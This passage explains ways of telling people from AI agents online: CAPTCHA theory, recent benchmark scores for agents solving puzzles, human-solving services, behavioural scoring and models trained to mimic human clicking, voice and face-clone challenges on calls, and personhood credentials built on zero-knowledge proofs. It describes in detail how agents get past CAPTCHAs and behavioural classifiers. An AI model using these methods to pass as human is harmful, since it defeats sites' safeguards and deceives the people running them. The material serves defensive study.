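A forum that admits hundreds of members a day can't have a moderator put trick questions to each one, so it needs a test that software can set and mark. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, worked out the theory of such tests. One of their examples is an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, which the technology site Slashdot ran in November 1999. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times. Students at MIT responded with their own program, and MIT finished ahead by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

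### A test that rests on an unsolved problem

Von Ahn and colleagues describe a CAPTCHA with three numbers, α, β and η. At least a share α of the population must be able to pass it with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve a "hard" AI problem, meaning one that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree would be difficult to solve. Yahoo's sign-up page used one of the group's designs, which asked people to read a distorted word because software was then bad at doing so.

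The group saw a benefit either way. If nobody wrote such a program, websites had a working test, and if somebody did, AI had advanced. But the group could not prove that no program would ever pass, and noted that many researchers expected software to solve all such problems eventually. A CAPTCHA therefore works only as long as people are better than software at the task.

Unlike a codeword, a CAPTCHA does not depend on a shared secret. Von Ahn and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, except for the random choices behind each puzzle. They rule out a test based on a large secret book, for instance, because an attacker who got hold of the book could pass without any progress in AI. A CAPTCHA can therefore fail without a leak. A leaked codeword exposes one family, whereas a model that reads distorted words defeats every site that relies on them, however careful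 those sites have been.

Instructions help an agent less with CAPTCHAs than with direct questions. An operator can tell any model to say "I'm human", but has to know the answer to tell it where a slider should stop. If the agent fails, the operator has to get a better model, train one, or find a person to help.

### From the scores of 2025 to the newest ones

Most tests in 2025 found a wide gap between people and machines. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a web browser on 225 puzzles of 20 types. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Halligan, which solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges without training on them. Roundtable, which sells systems for proving that users are human, reported 75 trials in *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. The trials used Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2,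 which asks visitors to pick out squares containing, say, traffic lights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) compared seven models on 18 types of puzzle.

Newer models and specially trained ones have since beaten those scores on many types of puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types, letting each model see the result of every action before choosing the next. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 puzzles, mostly from real websites, and gave more weight to the types a web user would meet most often. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 20 types and tested it on 4,000 new puzzles.

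The newest results come from *TuringSpace*, in which Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents have largely solved the older benchmarks. Their 125 tasks, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor, require an understanding of three-dimensional space.

| Test | Date | Highest score for an agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, *Open CaptchaWorld* | 2025 | 40.0% (OpenAI o3) | 93.3% |
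| Teoh and colleagues, Halligan | 2025 | 60.7% (GPT-4o with extra tools) | – |
| Roundtable, reCAPTCHA v2 | 2025 | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *COGNITION* | December 2025 | 60.7% (GPT-5) | – |
| Song and colleagues, *HLL* | June 2026 | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | – |
| Wu and colleagues, *MirrorCAPTCHA* | July 2026 | 49.6% (trained 8B model) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CaptchaArena* | September 2026 | 71.7% (trained 9B model) | 94.1% |
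| Ding and colleagues, *TuringSpace* | November 2026 | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 94.1% |

The *TuringSpace* score was measured with the model's reasoning length set to medium. On one of the three sets of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% at medium and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. The researchers also added a sentence to each model's instructions authorising it to solve CAPTCHAs, and any operator could do the same.

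The rows are not comparable because the tests use different puzzles and give the model different tools for seeing and controlling the page. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% in *HLL*, but the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.3% for the same model on *Open CaptchaWorld* and 2.8% on a newer set of puzzles.

### Seeing the answer and completing the task

*COGNITION* tested each model by sending it a picture and an instruction and comparing its written answer with the correct one. On a live page, an agent that finds the right answer can still fail, because it also has to click or drag in the right place, notice what has changed, and submit before time runs out.

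*MirrorCAPTCHA* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's selections on a 16-square puzzle scored about 70% for similarity to the correct selection, but it got the whole puzzle right less than 15% of the time. In another puzzle, a model correctly picked out a truck among pineapples but clicked slightly off target. Some agents scored zero on six types of puzzle because their browser tool treats a picture as a single object, so they could not click on anything inside it.

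Roundtable's agents had trouble with pages that changed. Some reCAPTCHA puzzles replace a square with a new picture after each click, and the agents often mistook this for an error and tried to undo it. GPT-5 did worst partly because it reasoned for so long that its challenges expired.

Much of the small model's apparent gap in ability in *CaptchaArena* came from failing to submit an answer. Before training, it solved 11.4% of the puzzles overall and submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically and no more than 0.5% on any of the other sixteen. After a first round of training, it submitted an answer in 96.8% of its attempts, and its overall score rose to 70.5%.

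*HLL* made the pages harder in stages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0% on clean pages, 79.2% when other content cluttered the page, and 62.0% on harder versions of five of the puzzle types. On eight types, the model's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8% when the site also checked whether its recorded actions fitted a genuine solution. This last stage tests the claimant's behaviour as well as its ability to solve the puzzle, and the next section covers behavioural checks.

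The strongest models mostly no longer fail because of clumsy clicking. Ding and colleagues examined 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found none in which the model had simply clicked the wrong spot. In 57.1% of them, the deciding error was misreading the picture. A low score on a live page in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that models lacked the ability to solve the puzzle, and a site that relied on such a score was partly relying on the models having bad tools.

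### More tries and more puzzles

Sites usually let visitors try again, because people fail too. If an agent passes with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *k* tries is:

*P*(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

An agent that solves only 40% of puzzles and is allowed five tries at each login will get through 92% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>), using 2.3 tries on average. Puzzles with that solve rate won't stop most bots unless the site also limits the number of tries.

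Real attempts are not fully independent. The trained model in *CaptchaArena* solved 70.5% of puzzles on one attempt and 86.0% within five attempts at the same puzzle, but the formula predicts 99.8%. The gap is partly because some types of puzzle are much harder for the model than others. Its success rate rose from 42.2% to 91.0% on slider puzzles, close to the predicted 93.5%, but only from 9.6% to 27.5% on puzzles that ask for every square containing an object, where the formula predicts 40%. An agent that drags a slider slightly too far may get it right next time, but one that misreads a picture will often misread it again. Live sites normally show a new puzzle after a failure, which should bring the results closer to the formula.

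A published score may already include retries. Roundtable told its agents to try up to five challenges per trial, and they often tried more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60% is the share of trials it passed, so putting that number into the formula would count the retries twice. On single challenges, it solved 47.1% of the easiest kind and none of the hardest.

A site can reduce a program's chance of passing by requiring several correct answers. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a program that passes 10% of the time. If the site requires two passes in a row, the program's chance falls to 1%. They show that repetition can widen any gap between human and program success rates, but the number of puzzles required grows roughly with the inverse square of the original gap.

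The *TuringSpace* scores make it impractical to separate people from agents by setting many puzzles. Suppose every person solves 94.1% of the puzzles, every agent solves 74.1%, and the results are independent. To admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of agents, a site would have to set 33 puzzles and require 29 correct answers. People took an average of 33 seconds per puzzle, so the test would take about 18 minutes.

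### Paying people to solve them

If an agent can't solve a puzzle, its operator can send the puzzle to someone who can. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services, some of which use both software and human workers. The services' list prices range from 10 cents to $5 per thousand puzzles. For the most part, they succeeded every time against defences that showed visitors a puzzle.

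They did much worse against Google's reCAPTCHA v3, with an average success rate of 23%. This system scores the visitor's browser and behaviour instead of showing a puzzle. It was also the most common of the four defences the researchers looked for, with about two-thirds of the deployments they found on the landing pages of popular websites. Many sites evidently no longer rely on puzzles alone.

At the end of 2025, a person could be cheaper than a leading AI model at solving CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues compare the two costs. Earlier studies had put human solvers at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, with 80% to 90% of answers correct. If a worker charges 1 cent and gets 85% right, a pass costs about 1.2 cents. GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per pass on the types it solved well, and ten to a hundred times as much on the hardest types.

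Attackers can also run a small model on their own hardware instead of paying for each request to a large one. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that a trained model solved 71.0% of real-world puzzles without using any commercial model.

Human solvers defeat any CAPTCHA because, by definition, it has to be a puzzle that an ordinary stranger can solve with no special knowledge, and the attacker can hire such a stranger. A worker on another continent can find the traffic lights as well as Anna can, even though the worker doesn't know what the dog ate on the morning of the wedding. The attacker relays the puzzle to the worker and sends the site a correct answer that a human produced.

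Making a CAPTCHA harder has limited benefit because an attacker can use either an AI agent or a paid human worker, whichever is cheaper. Once the agent costs more than the worker, making the puzzle harder for machines doesn't raise the attacker's costs any further. The site can raise the worker's price only by making the puzzle slower for people, which also slows down honest visitors. A short time limit also harms honest visitors, because it blocks those who are slow.

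### Puzzles that software still fails

Designers can still look for tasks that people do much better than models. In December 2025, *COGNITION* identified six types on which the models averaged below 20%, and recommended basing future CAPTCHAs on five of them. Nine months later, *CaptchaArena* used the same types with new pictures. The table compares GPT-5's scores, after it had seen two worked examples of each type, with the highest scores in *CaptchaArena*'s main comparison.

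| Puzzle | GPT-5, December 2025 | Highest agent score, September 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an object to match a direction | 50% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Click icons in a given order | 25% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Place a dot at a described point | 0% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Click inside a described area | 0% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up the dice in a picture | 0% | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Select every square with an object | 0% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

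The *COGNITION* figures come from only a few puzzles, and the two studies used different set-ups, so it is uncertain how much each score rose. But three of the six types went from mostly unsolved to mostly solved in less than a year. The two types that remained hard for agents are also the two that people failed most often. On a different type, which asks for the unusual pictures in a set, the trained agent scored 85.7% and people 83.5%, so a correct answer is very slight evidence that the solver is a machine.

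More unusual designs have produced wider gaps. *COGNITION* cites IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 scheme based on optical illusions that reduced models to near-random guessing. The puzzles in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) depend on shapes that appear only through motion. People solved 99.6% of them and the best agent solved 16.8%, about what it would get by picking one of six answers at random. The agents used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many agents view a page as a series of still screenshots, so some of the gap may close when developers give them better access to video.

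In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could read ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form larger letters and digits. Each string contained 7 to 15 of these large characters. No model read any string correctly as text, and the best score with images was 0.16%. Chong suggests that processing text in chunks hides the grid on which the large characters are visible, but expects that extra training would eventually solve the problem for the models. The study did not test any people, so it measures only the models' ability.

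Chong's audio puzzles played a spoken question over other voices and offered five answers. Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 75% when the recording was clear. Five options are too few for a test that allows retries, because with five independent tries Gemini would pass 96% of the time and random guessing would pass 67% of the time.

Extra training threatens every design, because a site needs a program that makes endless new puzzles with their answers, and an attacker who can write or copy such a program has endless training data. Ding and colleagues used their own puzzle programs to produce 55,000 solved examples. Training on these raised a small model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model more than 250 times its size. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) raised another model's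 score from 39.3% to 84.2% on older types of puzzle. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate solver for each type of puzzle, which suits an attacker targeting only one website.

### What harder puzzles cost people

The human scores in these studies probably overstate how well a forum's members would do on the puzzles. *TuringSpace* tested three of its own researchers, and *CaptchaArena* tested two annotators. A forum's members include people who are older, less used to computers, or trying to join on a phone with a cracked screen.

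An average pass rate also doesn't show whether some people can't do the task at all. Under the definition by von Ahn and colleagues, a test that 95% of the population can pass may shut out the other 5% completely. They mention that colour-blind people might fail a test that depends on colours. Retries don't help someone who can't see the picture. Requiring many puzzles also magnifies smaller differences between people. In the 33-puzzle test, a person who solves 80% of puzzles instead of 94% would be admitted only about 18% of the time.

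The new designs exclude people in new ways. A blind person's screen reader would read ASCII art aloud as a string of punctuation, and a deaf person can't separate overlapping voices. Chong notes that overlapping speech is also harder for people listening in a second language. A site can offer a choice of picture or sound, but an attacker can then choose whichever their software handles better. If an agent solves 10% of a site's pictures and 48% of its recordings, the attacker will choose the recordings, so the harder pictures add no protection.

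Oommen and Sharma's participants saw AI as a critical aid, and an agent is the obvious way for a blind user to get past a picture puzzle. If a forum's puzzle blocks agents as its designers intended, it will turn away a blind person who uses one but admit a spammer who pays a sighted worker to solve it.

### A price on bulk access

A CAPTCHA can still make abuse unprofitable. At $3 per thousand puzzles, 10,000 forum accounts cost a spammer $30. If moderators delete most of the accounts quickly, and the accounts earn an average of only 0.2 cents each, the spammer makes $20 and loses $10 overall. Chong suggests that designers might accept that agents can solve the puzzles and aim to make each solution require a lot of computing time. This would deter people who need thousands of cheap accounts, but not a scammer with one valuable target, such as Anna's father.

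Passing a CAPTCHA is now weak evidence that a visitor is human. If half of the forum's applicants are agents that solve CAPTCHAs as well as GPT-6 Astra solved the *TuringSpace* tasks, one pass lowers the chance that an applicant is an agent from 50% to 44%. If the agents send their puzzles to workers who solve them as well as the other applicants do, the chance stays at 50%.

Nor does a pass show uniqueness. At 33 seconds per puzzle, one worker could open about 870 forum accounts in an eight-hour shift.

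## Behaviour traces and physical acts on live calls

A forum can record how a visitor solves a puzzle, or drop the puzzle and record how the visitor uses the page. An agent can't pass this kind of check just by getting the answer right. Similarly, a verifier on a phone or video call can ask the caller for a physical act, such as humming a tune or turning their head.

### Scoring how a visitor behaves

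*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile look for behaviour that would be unusual for a person and turn it into a risk score.

Cloudflare produces such a score by combining known browser "fingerprints", checks that run inside the page, and models trained on earlier traffic, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026). The site then decides which scores get a visitor let in, blocked or checked further. A newer Cloudflare system, Precursor, analyses behaviour throughout a session.

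Xu and Li also ran a small experiment on a test shopping site. They recorded 720 visits by 12 people, several simple scripts and three AI agents, and trained four classifiers on 40 features of each visit. The classifiers correctly labelled all 24 test visits by people they had not been trained on, and never labelled an automated visit as human. People generally scrolled and moved the pointer more. But none of the agents had been set up to pass as human, so the result is only weak evidence that the classifiers would detect agents that were. Xu and Li consider the timing of page requests unreliable evidence because it is easy to alter.

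### Same score, different clicks

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared people and agents that did equally well on the same task. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 100 people and kept the data from 97. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did the whole set 50 times.

Two of the tasks were CAPTCHAs that asked for squares containing a particular object. People and agents scored about the same, with no statistically detectable difference (*p* = 0.77). But the researchers could tell them apart by how they clicked, including whether they picked squares in sequence and how often they switched between rows and columns.

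Other tasks had their own measures of process. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks that carry different risks. The output is the player's winnings, and the process includes how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss.

Agents matched people's scores on 13 of the 30 tasks. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well a classifier could still tell them apart. The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen human as more human than a randomly chosen agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 when the classifier used only scores and 0.88 when it used how the tasks were done. A classifier with an AUC of 0.88 still ranks the agent above the human in 12% of pairs. Three of the four researchers also work for the company Proof of Human, which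 presumably has an interest in such tests.

### Agents trained to act like people

Rmus and colleagues used three tasks that they could present as text to test models trained to imitate people. One model was Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices in psychology experiments. The team also trained five open models in two ways. The first taught a model to copy individual human choices. The second also penalised the model when its habits over a whole run, such as staying with a winning deck, differed from the human average. The team did not test the easiest attack, which is to tell an agent to behave like a person.

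The table shows how often a classifier misclassified each kind of model as human. The last two rows are averages over the five models.

| Model | Measures used in training | Other measures, same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–8% (no such training) | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% (general training) | 43% | – |
| Trained to copy choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
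| Trained to match human habits | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The best model trained on habits passed 90.5% of the time, and even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 74% of the time. The training needed one graphics processor and recordings of about 50 people, which a serious spammer could afford.

The attack works only if the spammer knows what the site measures. A site that keeps this secret and changes its tasks should catch most of these models. It would also have to limit retries, as with CAPTCHAs.

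A hired worker leaves human traces without training. Continuous scoring can catch an agent that takes over afterwards, but only if the agent operates the page. A member who gets a post from a chatbot and types it into the forum by hand also leaves human traces.

### What scoring costs honest visitors

Scoring spares visitors the puzzle but collects more information about them. Xu and Li used browser characteristics, pointer movements, scrolling and the timing of requests. A forum that promised not to ask for names would record all of this and probably send it to an outside company. Xu and Li note that reliable scoring needs large amounts of varied data, which may favour providers that handle a lot of web traffic. Such a provider could, in principle, link one person's visits across many sites.

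Psychological tasks could reveal even more about a forum's members, and the forum has no need to know it. Rmus and colleagues used a set of tasks that includes tests of working memory and of how strongly someone prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For another task, they cite a study of impulsivity in current and former substance users.

Scoring also misjudges honest people. Someone who uses a keyboard or screen reader may hardly move the pointer. A site may also block a blind member who browses with an agent, just as it might by using a picture puzzle.

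One option is to let agents identify themselves. Xu and colleagues describe an extension of reCAPTCHA that recognises agents from signals they declare and then scores their apparent intent. This gives honest agents a way to gain access, but a spammer's agent can omit the declaration and try to pass as a person.

### Tests that machines pass and people fail

Some services want agents as users and need to keep others out. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a human might pose as an agent. Xu and colleagues propose a test, aCAPTCHA, that gives the claimant a long text and a question to answer within a time limit that a language model can meet but a person can't.

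They estimate the least time a person would need by adding up reading, deciding and typing. With their figures of 238 words a minute for reading, 0.35 seconds for a decision and 40 words a minute for typing, a text of *L* words and an answer of *A* words take at least this many seconds:

*T* = 60*L*/238 + 0.35 + 60*A*/40

Xu and Li's Proof-of-Agentness uses similar questions to keep out simple scripts rather than people. Its texts have a median length of about 820 words. By the formula, a person would need about 209 seconds to read a text of that length and type a one-word answer. The eight language models tested had median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds and got 96.5% of the answers right.

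The formula does not give a strict minimum, because people can skim. A script that only looked for text near the question's keywords got 21% of Xu and Li's questions right, so a person with a search box might sometimes answer in less time than the formula gives. Xu and colleagues checked their own time limits against simulated human reading, not real people.

Still, a correct answer after two seconds is good evidence that a machine helped, although a person may still have started the agent and be reading everything it does. An operator can tell an agent to wait, so a correct answer after four minutes is not evidence that a person worked alone.

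### Recognising a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well people judge voices. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two short recordings of each person.

In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same" about 80% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

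In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. If half of all callers were clones, a voice that a listener judged to be real would still have a 37% chance of being a clone.

Barrington and colleagues tested listeners on strangers' voices, in clips that averaged about five seconds. Listeners did better with longer clips, and a father who has heard Anna speak for twenty years may also do better. But he would be listening in a panic, over a phone line, to a voice made by newer software.

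Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners also tend to assume a cloned voice is human when they are unsure.

### Asking a caller to hum, turn or cover their face

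If listening isn't enough, the father can ask the caller to do something easy for Anna but hard for the software imitating her. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking a suspicious video caller to press on their nose or turn around. Face-swapping software learns mainly from ordinary views of a face, so it may fail to show the action or may distort the picture.

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, applied the idea to voices. The software they studied converts an attacker's speech into someone else's voice as the attacker talks. Its developers trained it on normal speech, and an attacker who has recordings of Anna talking probably has none of her humming. The researchers suggest tasks such as humming a particular tune, singing or laughing, and judge the response in four ways:

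- it must sound realistic
- it must be in the same voice as before
- it must contain the task
- it must begin within about a second

The second condition stops the attacker from switching off the software and humming in their own voice. Clapping is a poor challenge under this condition because a clap sounds the same whoever does it. The time limit prevents the attacker from preparing a better fake offline. It should also hinder the two-call relay that defeats rotating codes, because an agent would need several seconds to get the real Anna to hum.

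Detection was 91% to 100% accurate with these challenges, depending on the task, compared with 71% without them. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 tasks against a newer voice converter, using recordings of 100 people and 1.6 million fakes made from them. Six of the nine challenges that Yasur and colleagues had tested no longer worked well. Detection had an AUC of 0.70 for singing and 0.51 for clapping, but 0.97 for speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth and 0.92 for whispering.

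People were worse than software at detecting the fakes. On a difficult set that was half fake, people judged 72.6% of the clips correctly on their own and 79.4% with advice from software, while the software alone got 87.7%. Anna's father would have to judge by ear, without software. Yasur and colleagues add that people may ignore warning signs to avoid rejecting someone they know.

For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) recorded videos of 47 people doing eight tasks, then used three systems to put other participants' faces on them. Human judges distinguished the fake videos from the real ones with an AUC of 0.89, and an automated score did so with an AUC of 0.80. By the automated score, covering the face with a hand disrupted the fakes most and turning the head disrupted them least. The judges often saw the hand vanish behind the false face.

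In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested two current face-swapping tools on live video. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with someone else's face. The table gives the AUC of a detector that the researchers had not trained on either tool.

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Change expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
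| Turn or lean the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Covering the face was the best challenge in 2022, but against FaceFusion it now worked worse than asking the caller to hold still. The researchers had switched on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands visible in front of the false face. This probably explains the result, although they did not test without it. With only six volunteers, most of the other differences in the table could be due to chance.

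A random series of actions worked better than any single one. Averaged over all the actions in a session, the AUC was 0.988, compared with 0.878 for holding still. Fakes also took longer to complete an action, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 for genuine callers. Part of the delay is the time the software needs to produce the picture, so a faster computer might reduce it.

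The complete system missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. If a bank used it on every video call, with one call in a hundred fake and the same error rates, about 92% of the callers it rejected would be genuine.

### Who chose the words

All of these experiments on calls used human impostors. A person hummed, whispered or turned their head, and software changed the voice or face. A challenge succeeded when it exposed the software, even though the caller was human and, on a real call of this kind, would be choosing the words. The detection rates therefore measure how well the challenges reveal synthetic media, which human callers can use too.

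| Caller | Who chooses the words | Likely result of a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer using a voice converter | The scammer | Fail |
| A person who has lost their voice and speaks through a clone of it | That person | Fail |
| A hired person reading an agent's script in their own voice | The agent | Pass |
| An agent speaking in a cloned voice | The agent | Not tested in these studies |

The agent in the last row is the caller Anna's father is most worried about. *PITCH* left out text-to-speech systems because in 2024 they were poor at conveying emotion and rhythm, so an agent using one would probably have failed many of the tasks. Speech software has improved since then, and the paper's results can't show whether an agent could now hum in Anna's voice.

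The hired reader is less of a threat to the father, because a stranger reading aloud doesn't sound like Anna. If the reader uses a voice converter to sound like her, humming or whispering may expose it. So a physical challenge can help the father check whether the speaker is Anna, even though it doesn't show who wrote the words.

An employer interviewing a stranger over video has no known voice or face to compare with the candidate's. Suppose the candidate wears an earpiece and repeats answers from an agent listening to the call. When the interviewer asks, the candidate can hum a tune, turn to the left and cover one eye without any distortion, then go back to repeating the agent's answers.

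## How personhood credentials work

All the checks described so far take place during the conversation, so an operator can prepare an agent for them or have a person help. Personhood credentials rely on a check done earlier and elsewhere. An issuer, such as a government office or a company with a scanner, examines a person once and gives them a digital credential. The holder can then prove to any website that the examination took place, without repeating it.

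Adler and colleagues base this approach on AI systems' inability to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. Instructions don't help an agent do either. A well-written persona may let it pass a Turing test but won't let it produce a valid digital signature.

A credential certifies only the issuer's belief that the holder is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer. A forum that accepts the credential relies on the issuer's examination. The credential doesn't help Anna's father much, because a con artist can hold a genuine one.

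### The two requirements

Adler and colleagues first require "credential limits", meaning that an issuer "gives at most one credential to an eligible person". The issuer therefore has to check at enrolment whether the person already has one. Because people can sell their credentials or have them stolen, the issuer also has to make credentials expire or check regularly that the original holder still has them.

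The second requirement is "unlinkable pseudonymity". The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and their activity must be "untraceable by the issuer and unlinkable across service providers", even if all these organisations pool their records. A service should learn only that someone holds a valid credential and, if the holder agrees, that they have not used it there before.

These requirements conflict. To enforce the limit, the issuer has to recognise a person who comes back for a second credential, but nobody should be able to recognise that person elsewhere online. The solution is to divide the knowledge, so that the issuer knows who enrolled but not where they use the credential, and the forum knows only that someone has used one.

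### From enrolment to a forum account

Suppose that Anna wants to join the forum and the issuer relies on passports. One simple version of the process has four steps:

1. At enrolment, the issuer checks that the passport is genuine and belongs to Anna. It also checks that the passport number is not on its list of people who already have a credential, and then adds it.
2. At issuance, Anna's phone picks a long random number *k* and keeps it secret. The phone uses *k* to calculate a public value *P*, from which nobody can work out *k*, and the issuer adds *P* to a signed list of valid credentials.
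3. When Anna signs up, the forum sends her phone a fresh random challenge. The phone replies with a pseudonym *N* and a proof that *N* comes from a valid credential.
4. The forum checks the proof against the issuer's list and looks for *N* among its existing members. If the proof is valid and *N* is new, Anna gets an account.

The issuer takes no part in the last two steps, so it doesn't learn that Anna has joined the forum. Adler and colleagues add that an issuer can record that someone has used a passport number without recording which credential that person received.

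The issuer's signature on the list stops an agent from adding itself. A digital signature is a number that the issuer calculates from a message using a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. In some designs, the issuer signs each credential separately instead of keeping a list.

In either case, Anna can't just show her credential. If she showed the same *P* or the same signature to the forum and to a dating site, the two could match their records. She has to prove that she has a valid credential without revealing which one.

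### A proof that does not reveal the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published one such method in 1989. In this example with very small numbers, each result is the remainder after division by 23. Anna's secret is *k* = 7. Her public value is *P* = 13, the remainder for 2<sup>7</sup> = 128.

1. Anna picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends *t* = 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
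2. The forum sends a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. Anna calculates *r* + *ck* = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so she subtracts 22 and sends *s* = 3.
4. The forum checks that 2<sup>*s*</sup> equals *t* × *P*<sup>*c*</sup>. The first is 8. The second is 16 × 13<sup>3</sup> = 35,152, which also leaves 8.

The forum can be confident that Anna knows *k*, because anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same *t* could calculate *k* from the two answers. Someone who doesn't know *k* can therefore prepare for only one challenge. In this example, they would pass one time in eleven. Real systems use so many possible challenges that the chance of passing without *k* is negligible.

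The forum learns nothing about *k* because *r* hides it. The forum could even have produced a record like this on its own by choosing *c* and *s* first and then computing the *t* that fits them.

This proof still uses *P*, which would identify Anna's credential. A personhood proof instead proves a statement such as "I know a secret that matches one of the public values on the issuer's list", without revealing which value. Anna's anonymity then depends on the length of the list. If the issuer has enrolled only three people, the forum knows that she is one of the three.

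Modern phones can handle such proofs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a published scheme suited to the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. With it, a phone can prove in under a second that it holds a validly signed credential that has not expired or been cancelled. The scheme does not yet produce pseudonyms, which the forum would also need.

### A different pseudonym for each service

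Anna's phone calculates the pseudonym with a hash function *H*, which nobody can practically reverse:

*N* = *H*(*k*, service, period)

Here "service" is the forum's web address and "period" is the length of time a limit applies. Cryptographers call *N* a nullifier. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the *k* in this formula is the same one that produced the public value on the issuer's list. Otherwise Anna could make up a new *N* each time.

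The table shows some invented pseudonyms, shortened to four characters.

| Who signs up | Service | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | The forum | 7f3a |
| Anna, second attempt | The forum | 7f3a |
| Ben | The forum | 05d8 |
| Anna | A dating site | c91e |

The forum catches Anna's second attempt because it already has a member with the pseudonym 7f3a. If the forum bans 7f3a, Anna can't come back with the same credential, even though the forum never learns her name.

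If the forum and the dating site compare their lists, they won't find a match. They would have to guess *k* to find out whether 7f3a and c91e belong to the same person, and a 256-bit *k* has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values.

This only works if Anna's phone fills in the service's address correctly. If two sites could both ask for a pseudonym calculated for "example.com", they would receive the same one. Porcelli discusses a draft internet protocol called MoLE in which the pseudonym doesn't depend on the site. Anna's pseudonym would then either identify her across sites or limit her to one site per period.

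If the forum uses the same value permanently, each credential gets only one account. If the period is a month, Anna gets a new pseudonym on the first of every month, which suits a limit on free messages but would also let a banned member return within weeks. Worldcoin's documentation for its blockchain, World Chain, describes a version that includes the month, the year and a counter. The system rejects reused values, so the counter's range determines how many times each person can use the system per month.

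### Why the pseudonym has to come from a secret

Systems based on passports could use a simpler formula. The chip in a passport contains the government's digital signature, so the phone could use a hash of that signature as the pseudonym. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications* describes this as a naive solution. The hash stops someone from using a passport twice, but a government that kept a copy of the signature could calculate the same hash and identify the user.

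*zk-X509* (2026) makes a similar point about digital certificates. Banks and government portals see a certificate's public key in normal use, so a pseudonym based on that key would let any of them track the certificate's owner. The system instead has the owner sign a fixed piece of text with the private key and uses a hash of that signature as the pseudonym.

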